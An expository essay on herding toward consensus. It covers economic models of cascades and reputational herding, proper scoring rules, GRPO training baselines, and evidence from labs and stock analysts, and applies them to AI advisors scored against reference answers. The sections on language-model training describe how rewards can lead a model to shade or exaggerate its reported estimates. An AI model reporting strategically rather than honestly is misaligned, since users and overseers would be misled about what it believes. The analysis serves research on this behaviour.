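# Herding toward consensus in AI advisors judged against a reference answer or peer group

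## Honest estimates, and four ways of being judged against others

Herding, in the study of advice, means reporting something closer to the prevailing opinion than one's own evidence supports. Economists have written about it since the early 1990s, mostly in studies of fund managers, stock analysts and professional forecasters. It has recently become a question about AI systems too, because their developers often score them against a market price, a majority vote or an earlier model. Human and AI advisors are judged against other answers for much the same reason. Those answers are available when the truth is not yet known, is too expensive to establish, or will never be known.

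An advisor's honest estimate is the report she would give if she stated exactly what she believes after weighing all her evidence. Suppose she honestly estimates a 0.7 chance that a bill before parliament passes, while the consensus, which may be an average, a median, a market price or the most common answer of a group, is 0.5. If she reports 0.6, she is herding. If she reports 0.85, she is exaggerating, which means going beyond her honest estimate in the direction her own evidence points. A contrarian report moves away from the consensus in order to be different, regardless of the evidence, as when an advisor who privately agrees with the crowd at 0.5 announces 0.2 to get noticed. Finance uses the words a little differently. Cipriani and Guarino (2010), in *Herd Behavior and Contagion in Financial Markets*, call it herding when traders follow the market and contrarianism when they go against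 it. Outsiders often cannot tell exaggeration from contrarianism, or either of them from honest disagreement, because they cannot see what the advisor believes.

The grader compares the report with a reference answer, which may be the truth or only somebody's estimate of it. Most of the problems arise when it is an estimate.

### Copying because others know something

People can agree without copying one another. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, give the example of many investors selling shares at once after a sudden rise in interest rates. Each investor is reacting to public news rather than to the other investors. They call this spurious herding. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2001), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, call it clustering and exclude it from their account of herding.

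Real copying has two quite different sources. One is that other people know things. The standard model of this is the informational cascade, and Bikhchandani and Sharma work through a small version. Investors decide one after another whether to back a project that is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1. Each gets a private hint, good or bad, which is right with a probability between 0.5 and 1, such as 0.7. Each also sees what the earlier investors did, but not their hints.

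Angela goes first and follows her hint. Bob sees her invest and infers that her hint was good. If his own is good, he invests; if it is bad, the two hints cancel, leaving even odds, and he tosses a coin. Suppose that both invested and that Claire's hint is bad. Her hint cancels Angela's good one, so the only evidence left is Bob's decision. Bob is more likely to have invested if the project is good (0.85) than if it is bad (0.65), so Claire puts the chance of a gain at about 0.57 and invests against her own hint. David learns nothing from her decision, since she would have invested either way. He and everyone after him therefore face the same choice she did, and they invest whatever their own hints are.

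Cascades start quickly and are based on little information. Even when the hints are barely more reliable than a coin toss, the probability that a cascade has started after four investors is above 0.93. If each hint is right 55 percent of the time, the crowd ends up on the wrong choice with probability 0.434, only slightly better than the 0.45 for a person who decides alone. A modest piece of public news can break a cascade.

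Yet Claire is not herding in the sense defined above, because Angela's and Bob's decisions are part of her evidence and her honest estimate really is 0.57. The investors after her are worse off because they never learn her hint. Bikhchandani and Sharma imagine investors who care about everyone's returns equally. In most such cases, the investor in Claire's position turns the project down, at some cost to herself, to let the others know what she saw. Claire's hint also stays hidden partly because she can only answer yes or no. If she had announced a probability, the next investor could have inferred her hint, since she would have said 0.57 after a bad one and 0.88 after a good one. A price that moves with every trade can also reveal hints. In a 1998 model by Avery and Zemsky, which Bikhchandani and Sharma summarize, Angela's purchase raises the price to 0.4. Bob, with a bad hint, values the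 project at zero and declines to buy, so his hint becomes public and no cascade starts. Herding can still occur if traders are also unsure how well informed the others are.

The other reason advisors copy is how they are judged. An advisor may know that 0.7 is the better estimate and still say 0.6 because of what will happen to her if she doesn't. The two reasons can be told apart by whether an advisor would still copy if her pay depended only on accuracy, as Claire would.

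### Scores that make honesty pay

Rewarding accuracy takes care, because not every measure of accuracy rewards honesty. If the grader checks only whether a forecast falls on the right side of one half, 0.7 and 0.99 earn the same mark whatever happens. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that this kind of score cannot distinguish forecasts on the same side of the threshold.

The usual remedy goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its common modern form the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with the first attempt at a score that a dishonest forecaster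 could not play. To see why it works, let p be the advisor's belief and x her report. She expects a score of p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x², which rearranges to

(x − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her report doesn't affect the second term. The first is zero when x equals p and positive otherwise, so she does best by reporting what she believes. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) reaches the same result by setting a derivative to zero. If her belief is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, and any other report gives a worse one.

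*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if nothing else ties with it. The Brier score is strictly proper, as is the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The right-side-of-a-half mark is proper but not strictly proper, because any forecast on the same side of a half as the forecaster's true belief gets the same expected score as the honest one.

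### Target, baseline, rival, evidence

A reference answer can affect the advisor's reward in at least four ways, and her best report depends on which one applies.

The mildest way uses the crowd as a baseline. The grader subtracts the advisor's Brier score from the crowd's and gives her the difference. A crowd at 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, and she expects to score 0.21 with an honest 0.7, so her expected lead is 0.04. In general, if she reports x, her honest estimate is p and the crowd's number is c, her expected lead is (p − c)² − (x − p)². She controls only x, so her best choice is still x = p. Waghmare and Ziegel state the
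general principle that adding a quantity that depends only on the outcome to a score doesn't change which forecast is best.

The principle has conditions that are easy to break. One is that her report must not feed into the crowd's number. In a group of ten where the other nine say 0.5, and where the grader subtracts the Brier score of the ten-person average, her best report drops to about 0.68. Shading her number moves the average slightly further from her own belief, which raises the average's expected error and so benefits her. Another condition is that she must not be averse to risk. An advisor who repeats the crowd's number has a lead of exactly zero in every outcome, and the variance of the lead grows with the squared distance between her number and the crowd's. If she dislikes variance, she will act as though there were a penalty for straying from the crowd. Bikhchandani and Sharma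 describe a similar model by Maug and Naik (1996), in which a risk-averse fund manager's pay falls as a benchmark does better, so she skews her portfolio towards the benchmark's further than she would with her own money.

When the crowd serves as a target, the grader penalizes distance from it directly. If the grader adds the squared distance between her report and the crowd's to her Brier score, with equal weight, she does best by minimizing (x − p)² + (x − c)², which puts her report halfway between p and c, at 0.6. With a weight of w on the second term, her best report is (p + wc)/(1 + w), which is 0.55 when w is 3. If only closeness to the crowd counts, she reports 0.5 whatever her evidence.

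| Report | Expected Brier score | Expected lead over the crowd | Expected Brier score plus squared distance from the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.03 | **0.23** |
| 0.7 | **0.21** | **0.04** | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Herding from 0.7 to 0.6 worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.01, so small penalties for disagreement can produce a good deal of conformity.

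Having to beat the crowd pushes her the other way. Suppose the grader gives a prize only to the best score. Against the crowd alone, every report above 0.5 wins if the bill passes and loses if it fails, so she has no incentive to choose her honest estimate of 0.7 over any other figure above 0.5. If a second rival reports 0.8, a report of 0.7 can't win, because the rival wins if the bill passes and the crowd wins if it fails. A report of 0.81 wins with probability 0.7. Paying only the winner can therefore favour exaggeration, even though the underlying score is strictly proper.

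Lastly, the judge may compare the advisor's forecast with other people's to infer how able she is. A client who cannot assess a forecast on its merits may still notice whether it resembles what other supposedly competent people say. The advisor's best response depends on what the judge takes disagreement to mean. Dissent looks like incompetence if the judge thinks able advisors mostly see the same thing, but agreement does if the judge thinks able advisors see what others miss. Economists call the advisor's interest in being thought able her career concerns, and their models of reputation show when it conflicts with giving useful advice.

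### How reward trains a language model

In the AI cases, the advisor is a language model, and changes to its parameters take the place of pay. The model assigns probabilities to possible next words, or pieces of words, and so to whole answers. This probability distribution is its policy. In reinforcement learning, a program samples answers from the policy, a grader gives each one a reward, and the program adjusts the parameters to make well-rewarded answers more probable. Each sampled answer has an advantage, a number that determines how much to raise or lower that answer's probability.

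In symbols, write π(y) for the probability of answer y and ∇ log π(y) for the change in the parameters that raises it fastest. The update is the average, over the sampled answers, of

A(y) × ∇ log π(y),

where A(y) is the advantage. In the simplest version A(y) is just the reward. Training works better if one first subtracts a baseline b, so that an answer gains probability when it beats some standard and loses it when it falls short. One might worry that this alters what the model learns. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, give the short argument that settles the matter. If b does not depend on the answer, its contribution to the expected update is

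b × Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = b × Σ ∇π(y) = b × ∇1 = 0,

with the sums running over all possible answers. The probabilities add up to one before the update and after it, so an equal push on every answer has nowhere to go. The baseline affects how noisy the update is and leaves its average direction alone. This is the subtraction of the crowd's Brier score over again.

Where should b come from? An older method trained a second model, about as large as the first, to predict it. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, replaced that second model with something much cheaper. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question (64 of them in their own training run) and scores each against the group:

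Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s.

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a right answer to a maths problem earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight answers are right, then m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43. The right answers get advantages of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

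The average m depends partly on the answer being judged, because it includes that answer's own reward. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that this does no harm. For a group of G answers, rᵢ − m equals (G − 1)/G times the difference between rᵢ and the mean reward of the others. With eight answers, every advantage shrinks to seven-eighths of its size, and a slightly larger step makes up for it. Subtracting the average score is therefore harmless, unlike subtracting the score of the average forecast.

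Dividing by s changes how much each question counts. For right-or-wrong rewards, it does not change which answers gain and which lose, because all the answers to one question share the same s. Without the division, the two right answers above get +0.75 and the six wrong ones −0.25. With it, those figures more than double, while in an evenly split group they exactly double. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a difficulty bias, because questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right receive extra weight. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, uses rᵢ − m alone and also drops a term that depends on the length of the answer. Bay and Yearick estimate, from a collection of 215,608 maths problems, that the division raises the share of the learning signal that falls on the very easy and very hard ones from 13.9 to 24.7 percent.

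The full GRPO objective also includes a penalty for departing from a reference model, which is a fixed earlier version of the model in training. So a single formula can combine two of the four roles, with the other sampled answers supplying a baseline and the reference model serving as a target.

Subtracting a baseline doesn't change what the developer's chosen reward trains the model to do, whether or not that reward is a good one. If the developer rewards agreement with a majority, the model still learns to agree just as steadily when the group's mean is subtracted.

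### Reasoning about a judge, and selection by training

Economic models of herding describe an advisor who has a belief, predicts how her judge will receive each possible report, and picks the one that serves her best. Training can produce herding without this reasoning. If the penalized score from the example above is used as a reward, answers near 0.6 will score higher than answers near 0.7, and the update will make them more common whether or not the model has any notion of a judge. Hirshleifer and Teoh note something similar in animals. Birds, fish and mammals imitate one another in choosing food, mates and territory, and natural selection may have shaped the habit according to its advantages and disadvantages without any rational analysis by the animals. Most cases in which training shapes an AI advisor also involve selection without such analysis.

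Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, give a very simple example. Their toy "language model" is a table that cannot reason. For each of 20 categories of question, it has one adjustable parameter for every probability from 0.01 to 0.99. They trained it on uncertain yes-or-no outcomes with the logarithmic score as the reward. That score is strictly proper, so a strategic advisor under the same reward would have told the truth. Standard GRPO nevertheless drove the table to the ends of its range, 0.01 where the true rate was below a half and 0.99 where it was above. When they removed the division by s and kept everything else, its forecasts matched the true rates closely. Knowing the reward is therefore enough to predict what an advisor who reasons will report, but predicting what a trained policy will report also requires knowing the update rule.

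A strategic advisor and a trained policy also respond differently to a remedy. If the judge announces a better scoring rule, the advisor can change her report right away, but the policy keeps its habit until someone trains it again, even in conversations that nobody is scoring. The word "belief" also fits a trained policy less well. One workable stand-in for a model's honest estimate is the forecast that the same model would give, from the same evidence, after sound training on a proper score against real outcomes, though few developers have such a version to compare with. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers may well report strategically and follow a trained habit at the same time, and its answers alone will not show which of the two produced them.

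## Managers and experts who protect a reputation

Most fund managers and economic forecasters work for a reputation rather than a fixed score. Their future earnings depend on how able a client or employer thinks they are after watching what they do and how things turn out. Keynes remarked in 1936 that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". In 1990, economists published the first model in which sensible employers give managers a reason to behave that way. Later models differ on whether advisors with career concerns copy other people or contradict them, mostly because the models assume different things about what an advisor knows about her own ability and what employers are willing to pay for.

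### Sharing the blame

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers who are either smart or dumb, though nobody knows which, including the managers themselves. Two managers, Anita and Ben, decide one after the other whether to invest in the same kind of project. Each first gets a private good or bad signal about whether the project will be profitable, which is informative if the manager is smart and noise if the manager is dumb. Ben also sees Anita's choice before making his own. Everyone then learns whether the project was a good one, and employers revise their opinion of each manager based on both choices and the outcome. The managers care only about that opinion, not about the project's profits.

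Scharfstein and Stein add the important assumption that smart managers' signals resemble one another. Moreno de Barreda (2011) writes in *Reputational Herding* that smart managers "observe a piece of the same truth", while dumb ones see unrelated noise. Some shocks are impossible to foresee and mislead all smart managers at once, so smart managers tend to be wrong together.

Some numbers show what follows. Suppose that good and bad projects are equally likely, that half of all managers are smart, and that a smart manager's signal is right three times in four. Two smart managers always get the same signal. A dumb manager's signal is a coin toss. Now let employers take both choices at face value, as if each manager had simply followed his or her signal, and suppose that both turned out to be right. If both are smart, this happens with probability 3/4, because they share one signal. If only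 one of them is smart the probability is 3/8, and if neither is, it is 1/4. The four combinations of smart and dumb were equally likely to begin with, so the chance that Ben is smart is

(3/4 + 3/8) / (3/4 + 3/8 + 3/8 + 1/4) = 9/14,

or about 0.64. The same arithmetic gives Ben's reputation in the other cases.

| | Ben right | Ben wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Anita right | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Anita wrong | 0.50 | 0.50 |

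A mistake in company costs Ben far less than a mistake made alone. If he is wrong along with Anita, employers still give him an even chance of being smart, since an unforeseeable shock may have fooled them both. If he is wrong while she is right, they can be fairly sure that he was guessing. (Keynes slightly overstated the case, at least for these numbers. Failing conventionally and succeeding unconventionally both leave Ben at 0.50.)

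Suppose Anita invests and Ben's signal is bad. The two signals cancel, so he thinks the project is equally likely to succeed or fail. If he follows his own signal, he will be either right alone or wrong alone, and his expected reputation is the average of 0.50 and 0.17, which is 0.33. If he copies her, it is the average of 0.64 and 0.50, which is 0.57, so he copies her. If his signal were good, he would invest anyway, with an expected reputation of 0.60, so he does what Anita did whatever his signal is. Anita has nobody to copy. Her signal is right more often than not, and employers will put her reputation at 0.60 if she is right and 0.33 if she is wrong, so she follows her signal.

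The 0.57, however, assumes that employers don't realize what Ben is doing. Economists look for an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which each side does the best it can and has correct expectations about the other. In the herding equilibrium, employers know that Ben would have invested whatever his signal was, so they learn nothing about him from his investment. Whether the project succeeds or fails, they still give him an even chance of being smart and change only their opinion of Anita.

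Ben would do worse by going back to following his signal, because employers who saw him break the pattern would naturally assume that he was acting on a contrary signal. On that assumption, a dissenter ends up at 0.50 or 0.17, which has an expected value of 0.33 to Ben, while copying gives him a certain 0.50. The argument depends on how employers would interpret a choice that they never see in equilibrium, and other interpretations are possible. Moreno de Barreda points out that Ben might equally well do the opposite of what Anita does every time, because his choice means only what employers take it to mean.

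Ben gains nothing from herding on average. If everyone were honest and employers knew it, he would agree with Anita five times in eight. His expected reputation would be 0.60 when they agreed and 0.33 when they didn't, which averages to the same 0.50. The firm's owners, however, lose from his herding. Suppose a good project earns 1 and a bad one loses 1.5. With only Anita's good signal, the project is worth 0.06 on average, so she is right to invest. With Ben's bad signal as well, it is worth −0.25, and an owner who saw both signals would refuse it, but Ben invests anyway. Unlike Claire in the informational cascade, he would stop copying if his pay depended on the project's profits.

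### Do smart people have to make the same mistakes?

Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required the shared signal, and in the example they seem to be right. If two smart managers' signals were independent given the true state of the project, Ben's reputation would depend only on his own record, 0.60 if right and 0.33 if wrong, whatever Anita did. When his signal contradicted hers, either choice would be equally likely to be right. He would expect the same reputation from copying her as from being honest, so he would have no reason to copy.

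Ottaviani and Sørensen's 2000 comment, also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this tie occurs only because the odds are even. If the initial chance of a good project rises from 0.50 to 0.55 and the signals stay independent, Ben copies Anita's investment even when his own signal is bad. The two signals cancel, so his estimate returns to 0.55. Copying is then worth 0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.33, or 0.48, while dissent is worth 0.45. If a good project gains 1 and a bad one loses 1.5, the project he invests in still loses money on average.

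Scharfstein and Stein reached their conclusion by assuming that a manager can learn nothing about his own ability from his signal alone. With symmetric signals like these, that assumption holds only when the odds on the project are exactly even. Ottaviani and Sørensen add that even if it holds for Anita, it must fail for Ben, because her choice has shifted the odds before he looks at his own signal. In a long enough line of managers with independent signals, herding is certain to start, whatever the initial odds.

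Their argument makes reputational herding much more like a cascade. A manager looks smart by being right, so when earlier choices make one state of the world look more likely, he backs that state even if his own signal points the other way. But an investor in a cascade asks whether the project is worth its price, while Ben asks only whether it will probably succeed, so he will back a project that succeeds 55 percent of the time and loses money overall. Managers would herd this way even without shared signals, but shared signals strengthen the tendency because managers who are wrong together share the blame.

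In some settings the shared signal is still essential. If Anita's and Ben's projects are unrelated, he can't learn anything about his from her choice, and only a link between smart managers' signals could make him imitate her. Herding also depends on what a manager privately knows about his own ability. If the odds are even again and Ben has some encouraging private evidence about himself, then with independent signals he herds only if that evidence puts his chance of being smart below 0.53. When smart managers share a signal, the threshold rises to 0.67. A manager at 0.60 therefore herds only when the signal is shared, and one at 0.70 doesn't herd in either case. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that reputation makes people herd unless they know enough in advance about how good their own information is.

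### Vague forecasts from forecasters who want to look good

Ben can only say yes or no, which hides a good deal of what he knows. A forecaster who names a number could in principle reveal everything, and one might expect her to do so if she wants a name for accuracy. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, show that she won't. Their argument needs only one forecaster, with nobody to imitate, and the thing she herds towards is what the public already expected. (The other half of the article concerns forecasting contests, where the pressure runs the other way.)

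Suppose the public expects the economy to grow by 2 percent next year. A forecaster's private signal is 4 percent, and she considers it exactly as reliable as the public expectation, so her honest estimate is 3. When the growth figure comes out, an evaluator will check how close her signal was to it, because able forecasters get signals with smaller errors. If he assumes her forecast of 3 is honest, he can infer that her signal was 4. But she expects growth of 3, so she thinks her signal was probably a point too high and would rather he believed it was 3. An honest forecaster with a signal of 3 would forecast 2.5, so she forecasts 2.5.

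In general, let μ be the public expectation, s her signal, and w the weight that she honestly ought to give the signal. When both are normally distributed, w is the signal's precision (one divided by its variance) as a share of the two precisions added together. Then

honest forecast = μ + w(s − μ),

best forecast if taken at face value = μ + w²(s − μ).

Since w is less than one, squaring it pulls the forecast back towards μ. This effect disappears if her signal is perfect or if the public had no expectation to begin with. Otherwise, she discounts her signal twice for her own fallibility, once to get the estimate right and once to hide how far off her signal may have been.

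The trouble arises because the evaluator tries to look past the forecast and infer the forecaster's talent, which employers can hardly avoid doing. If he committed beforehand to judging her by the distance between her forecast and the outcome, she would do best to say 3, much as under the Brier score. She would also say 3 if he naively mistook her forecast for her raw signal.

Suppose the evaluator learns that she says 2.5 when her signal is 4. She is then no better off than when she told the truth, and again wants him to think her signal was 3. Any code that lets him recover her signal exactly has the same problem, so no such code can last. In the codes that do last, many different signals lead to the same message. The simplest has two messages, "high" for any signal above 2 and "low" for any below. A forecaster with a signal of 4 is content to say "high" because she thinks growth will probably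 turn out above 2, in which case "high" will help her reputation more than "low". The evaluator understands that "high" could mean any signal above 2. If the public expectation has a standard error of one percentage point, he takes "high" as a forecast of 2.56, which is average growth when she says it.

Her reports to an evaluator who knows her incentive to shade are therefore unbiased but vague. The average squared error is 1 with the public expectation alone, 0.68 with the two-message report, and would be 0.5 with her honest estimate. A reader who took her shaded number at face value would have an error of 0.625, slightly lower than with the two-message report, so in this example the evaluator's suspicion leads to a greater loss of information than shading would.

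This complicates the search for herding in real forecasts. If evaluators fully understood forecasters' incentives and forecasters cared only about reputation, a statistician would find no lean towards the consensus. A visible lean suggests either that some evaluators take forecasts at face value or, as Ottaviani and Sørensen also allow, that forecasters care about being accurate, not only about seeming accurate. The "yes men" Prendergast described in 1993 can look similar, but they slant their reports towards what the boss has probably found out for himself, whereas these forecasters slant theirs towards what everybody believed beforehand.

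In a companion article, *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) go beyond the normal distribution to a much wider class of signals. "Cheap talk" is the economists' term for messages that have no direct consequences for the sender and matter only through what the listener concludes from them. When signals can take a continuous range of values, full honesty is impossible for almost any combination of prior beliefs and preferences over reputation. It is possible in special cases, such as when the expert's signal is either exactly right or pure noise, because then only the true message has any chance of matching the outcome exactly. It is also possible if all outcomes seemed equally likely beforehand, so that there is no expected answer to lean towards. Honesty is easier to sustain with just two possible signals, as in Ben's case, where an expert consulted alone will tell the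 truth as long as the odds aren't too lopsided.

### When contradicting others looks clever

Ben doesn't know whether he is smart, and his employers value a smart manager equally whether or not another manager is also smart. Changing either assumption can turn herding into its opposite, which economists call anti-herding. The term covers both exaggeration and contrarian reports.

A forecaster who knows that her signal is three times as precise as the public expectation should give it a weight of 3/4. If the public expects 2 and her signal is 4, her honest estimate is 3.5. A colleague whose signal is only as precise as the public expectation would say 3. Able forecasters have more reason to depart from the public expectation, so an evaluator who knows this will take a bold forecast as a sign of talent. If he believes a forecaster is reporting her honest estimate, she gains by exaggerating.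 Ottaviani and Sørensen write in their article on professional forecasting that experts who want to seem accurate lean towards the expected answer if they don't know their own ability, and away from it if they know it well enough.

Even this depends on how the evaluator interprets the reports. *Reputational cheap talk* shows that if he expects forecasters to report their raw signals instead of their considered estimates, those who know their ability still lean towards the expected answer, though the abler ones lean less. When he interprets the reports correctly, they cannot all err in the same direction, because an expert who overstates her view must send the same message as another who understates his.

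*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who adjusts his investments over time and wants to pass for a fast learner. At first he exaggerates his own information. Later he becomes too conservative and won't change his investments when new information arrives, since a large revision would suggest that he had learned little before. The market in this model never sees the true state of the world. Ottaviani and Sørensen think this matters, since a bold forecast can embarrass the person who made it if the outcome is eventually known, but evaluators who never learn the outcome can judge only how bold the forecast was.

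The models also disagree about age. Prendergast and Stole have the young being rash and the old timid. If outcomes do come in and people learn about their own ability as they go, the order reverses, with beginners playing safe because they don't yet know how good they are. A more recent model puts the caution back at the top for another reason. In Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, an expert recommends either a safe option, which reveals nothing about her, or a risky one, whose success or failure everyone sees. She recommends the risky option only if its chance of success exceeds

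loss from a failure / (gain from a success + loss from a failure).

If a failure would lower an expert's reputation by 0.3 and a success would raise it by 0.1, she needs a chance of success of at least 0.75 to recommend the risk. When well-regarded experts have more to lose from a failure and not much more to gain from a success, their threshold is higher, so they recommend risks less often and are right more often when they do. A bonus of 0.2 paid only for success would lower the threshold in this example to 0.5.

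Levy (2004), in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, studies decision makers who receive advice. Those with career concerns contradict the prior and their advisers' recommendations too often, and some prefer not to ask for advice even when it is free. Advisers who care only about getting the right decision anticipate this and slant their advice to compensate, so the decision maker also receives worse information. Levy (2000), in *Strategic consultation in the presence of career concerns*, found that decision makers may contradict their advisers excessively even without any tournament or competition between experts. Ottaviani and Sørensen place Levy's model among those in which the expert knows her own ability.

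What employers are willing to pay for can have the same effect. Effinger and Polborn (2001), in *Herding and anti-herding*, assume that an expert is most valuable when he is the only smart one. If being the only smart one is worth enough more, the second expert contradicts the first. Suppose being smart is worth 1 to Ben if Anita is smart too and R if she isn't, and employers again take choices at face value. Two smart managers always see the same signal, so employers conclude that if Ben disagrees with Anita and is smart, he is the only smart one. By the same calculation as before, Ben copies Anita when R is below about 2.7. Between 2.7 and 6 he follows his own signal, so employers are right to take his choice at face value. Above 6 he contradicts her even when his signal agrees with hers, which is a contrarian report in the strict sense.

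Rivalry alone doesn't change the result. *Reputational cheap talk* proves that experts who report at the same time behave as each would alone, even if each suffers when the others are able. The proof assumes that their signals are independent given the truth and that each expert values a reputation by the average payoff it implies. Under those conditions, one expert's report can't change anyone's opinion of the others. Ben's case falls outside the proof because smart managers share a signal. When he disagrees with Anita, he casts doubt on her as well as on himself, so the premium matters to him. The proof also doesn't cover the case in which the expert with the best reputation gets the whole reward.

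Unequal reputations can give experts another motive to misreport. In *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2023), two experts with equal reputations can both be honest in equilibrium. When one starts out ahead, she may deliberately misreport to make the comparison between them less informative and keep her lead. She may even go against both her own signal and her rival's decision.

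### A laboratory test with coloured balls

These theories are hard to test in the field because outsiders can't see forecasters' private information. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) solved this problem by creating the information in an experiment. Each ball had a shell and a core, each coloured blue or orange. A participant acting as reporter saw only the shell and had to forecast the colour of the core. The ball was equally likely to come from an informative urn, in which shells and cores always matched, or an uninformative one, in which the shell gave no clue to the core. An evaluator saw the reporter's message and the core, then estimated the probability that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter earned more when this estimate was higher.

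Most balls had blue cores, six in ten in one treatment and eight in ten in the other. To keep things simple, the rules allowed only one kind of lie, saying "blue" after an orange shell, and reporters had to decide whether to lie before they saw the shell.

When six in ten cores are blue, the core under an orange shell is still orange two times in three. If the evaluator trusts a reporter who has seen an orange shell, the reporter can expect an assessment of 0.44 for saying "orange" and 0.22 for saying "blue". When eight in ten cores are blue, the core under an orange shell is more likely to be blue, and lying brings the higher expected assessment, 0.38 against 0.29. Honesty can therefore be an equilibrium in the first treatment but never in the second. The first treatment also has an equilibrium in which evaluators expect reporters to lie. They then learn nothing from the word "blue" and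 leave their assessment at 0.50, which is more than honesty would bring, so reporters do lie.

Experienced reporters chose the honest plan 49 percent of the time when six in ten cores were blue and 37 percent of the time when eight in ten were. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts and is statistically significant. The levels themselves are less informative, because a participant who picked a plan by tossing a coin would also be honest half the time, and because the rules allowed lies in only one direction, any such carelessness would count as a lean towards the expected colour. Individual behaviour is more informative. About 41 percent of reporters lied most of the time in both treatments, and 30 percent were mostly honest in both, including the one in which honesty cost them money. Only 15 percent switched from honesty to lying as the theory predicts.

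A wrong report of "blue" should count against the reporter less when reporters often lie, because a lie tells the evaluator little about the urn. Reporters lied more when eight in ten cores were blue than when six in ten were, yet evaluators judged wrong "blue" reports more harshly in the eight-in-ten case. After such a report, they put the chance of an informative urn at 30 percent on average, when the reporters' actual behaviour justified 44 percent. In the six-in-ten case they put it at 35 percent, when 40 percent was justified. Meloso and colleagues find that this pattern fits evaluators who treat accurate reports as truthful and inaccurate ones as lies. Such harshness makes lying less attractive, but it appeared mainly where lying was advantageous anyway.

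Meloso and colleagues also ran sessions with computers as evaluators. When the computer treated every report as honest, honesty rose by 17 percentage points, to about two-thirds, in the six-in-ten treatment and hardly changed in the eight-in-ten treatment. When the computer started with no fixed assumption about honesty and learned from the reports it received, reporters behaved as they had with human evaluators. Both conditions in the theory therefore seem to matter. The outcome has to be uncertain enough that an expert will report her own signal, and the evaluator has to trust her.

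The experiment tests only one part of the theory, the lean towards the expected answer. Reporters had no earlier report to copy, and they didn't know which urn their ball had come from, so they could not be tempted to show off superior knowledge. Meloso and colleagues recommend that firms relying on forecasters tie rewards to measured accuracy, through payments or formal ratings that don't depend on how much the client trusts the expert.

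## Stock analysts: evidence of copying and of exaggeration

Stock analysts give economists an unusually good chance to test these theories. An analyst at a brokerage publishes a forecast of a company's earnings per share, her competitors publish theirs, and some months later the company announces the actual figure. Many studies use one commercial database, the Institutional Brokers Estimate System (I/B/E/S), which records who forecast what and when. It can't record what the analysts believed, and researchers who deal with this limitation in different ways often reach different conclusions.

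The expectation that analysts herd comes in large part from a 1994 model by Trueman. Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues (2008) explain in *Do German security analysts herd?* that an analyst in this model may publish a forecast closer to the consensus than her information warrants, to look like a good forecaster. Weaker analysts are more inclined to do this.

### What boldness does to a career

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them after forecasts far from the consensus, even with accuracy held constant. Inexperienced analysts therefore had more reason to herd, and they did stay closer to the consensus. They were also less likely to publish early and revised their forecasts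 more often.

*How Does Past Forecast Behavior Affect Analysts' Employment Outcome?* (Marcelino, 2015), a later master's thesis, applied the same approach to roughly 18,500 US analysts from 1983 to 2013. Bold analysts again lost their jobs more often, but the effect was smaller, and it weakened after 2003, when regulators and the largest investment firms reached a settlement over conflicts of interest. Marcelino assumes that an analyst has lost her job when her forecasts stop appearing in I/B/E/S, but some of those analysts may have moved to a firm that doesn't contribute to the database.

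Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, tracked 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000, recording their moves to more or less prestigious houses. Extremely inaccurate analysts were about 62 percent more likely than others to move down the hierarchy, and extremely accurate ones were about 52 percent more likely to move up. But at any given level of accuracy, analysts whose forecasts were mostly above the consensus were 90 percent more likely to move up. When analysts covered shares that their own house had underwritten, accuracy mattered less to these moves and optimism mattered more. Brokerage houses therefore treat forecasts above and below the consensus differently, so a study that measures only distance from the consensus will mix the rewards for optimism with the penalties for boldness.

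These findings show that young analysts have a reason to herd. They also stay close to the consensus, but this is weaker evidence that they actually herd, because a beginner with less precise information should stay closer to the consensus even when forecasting honestly.

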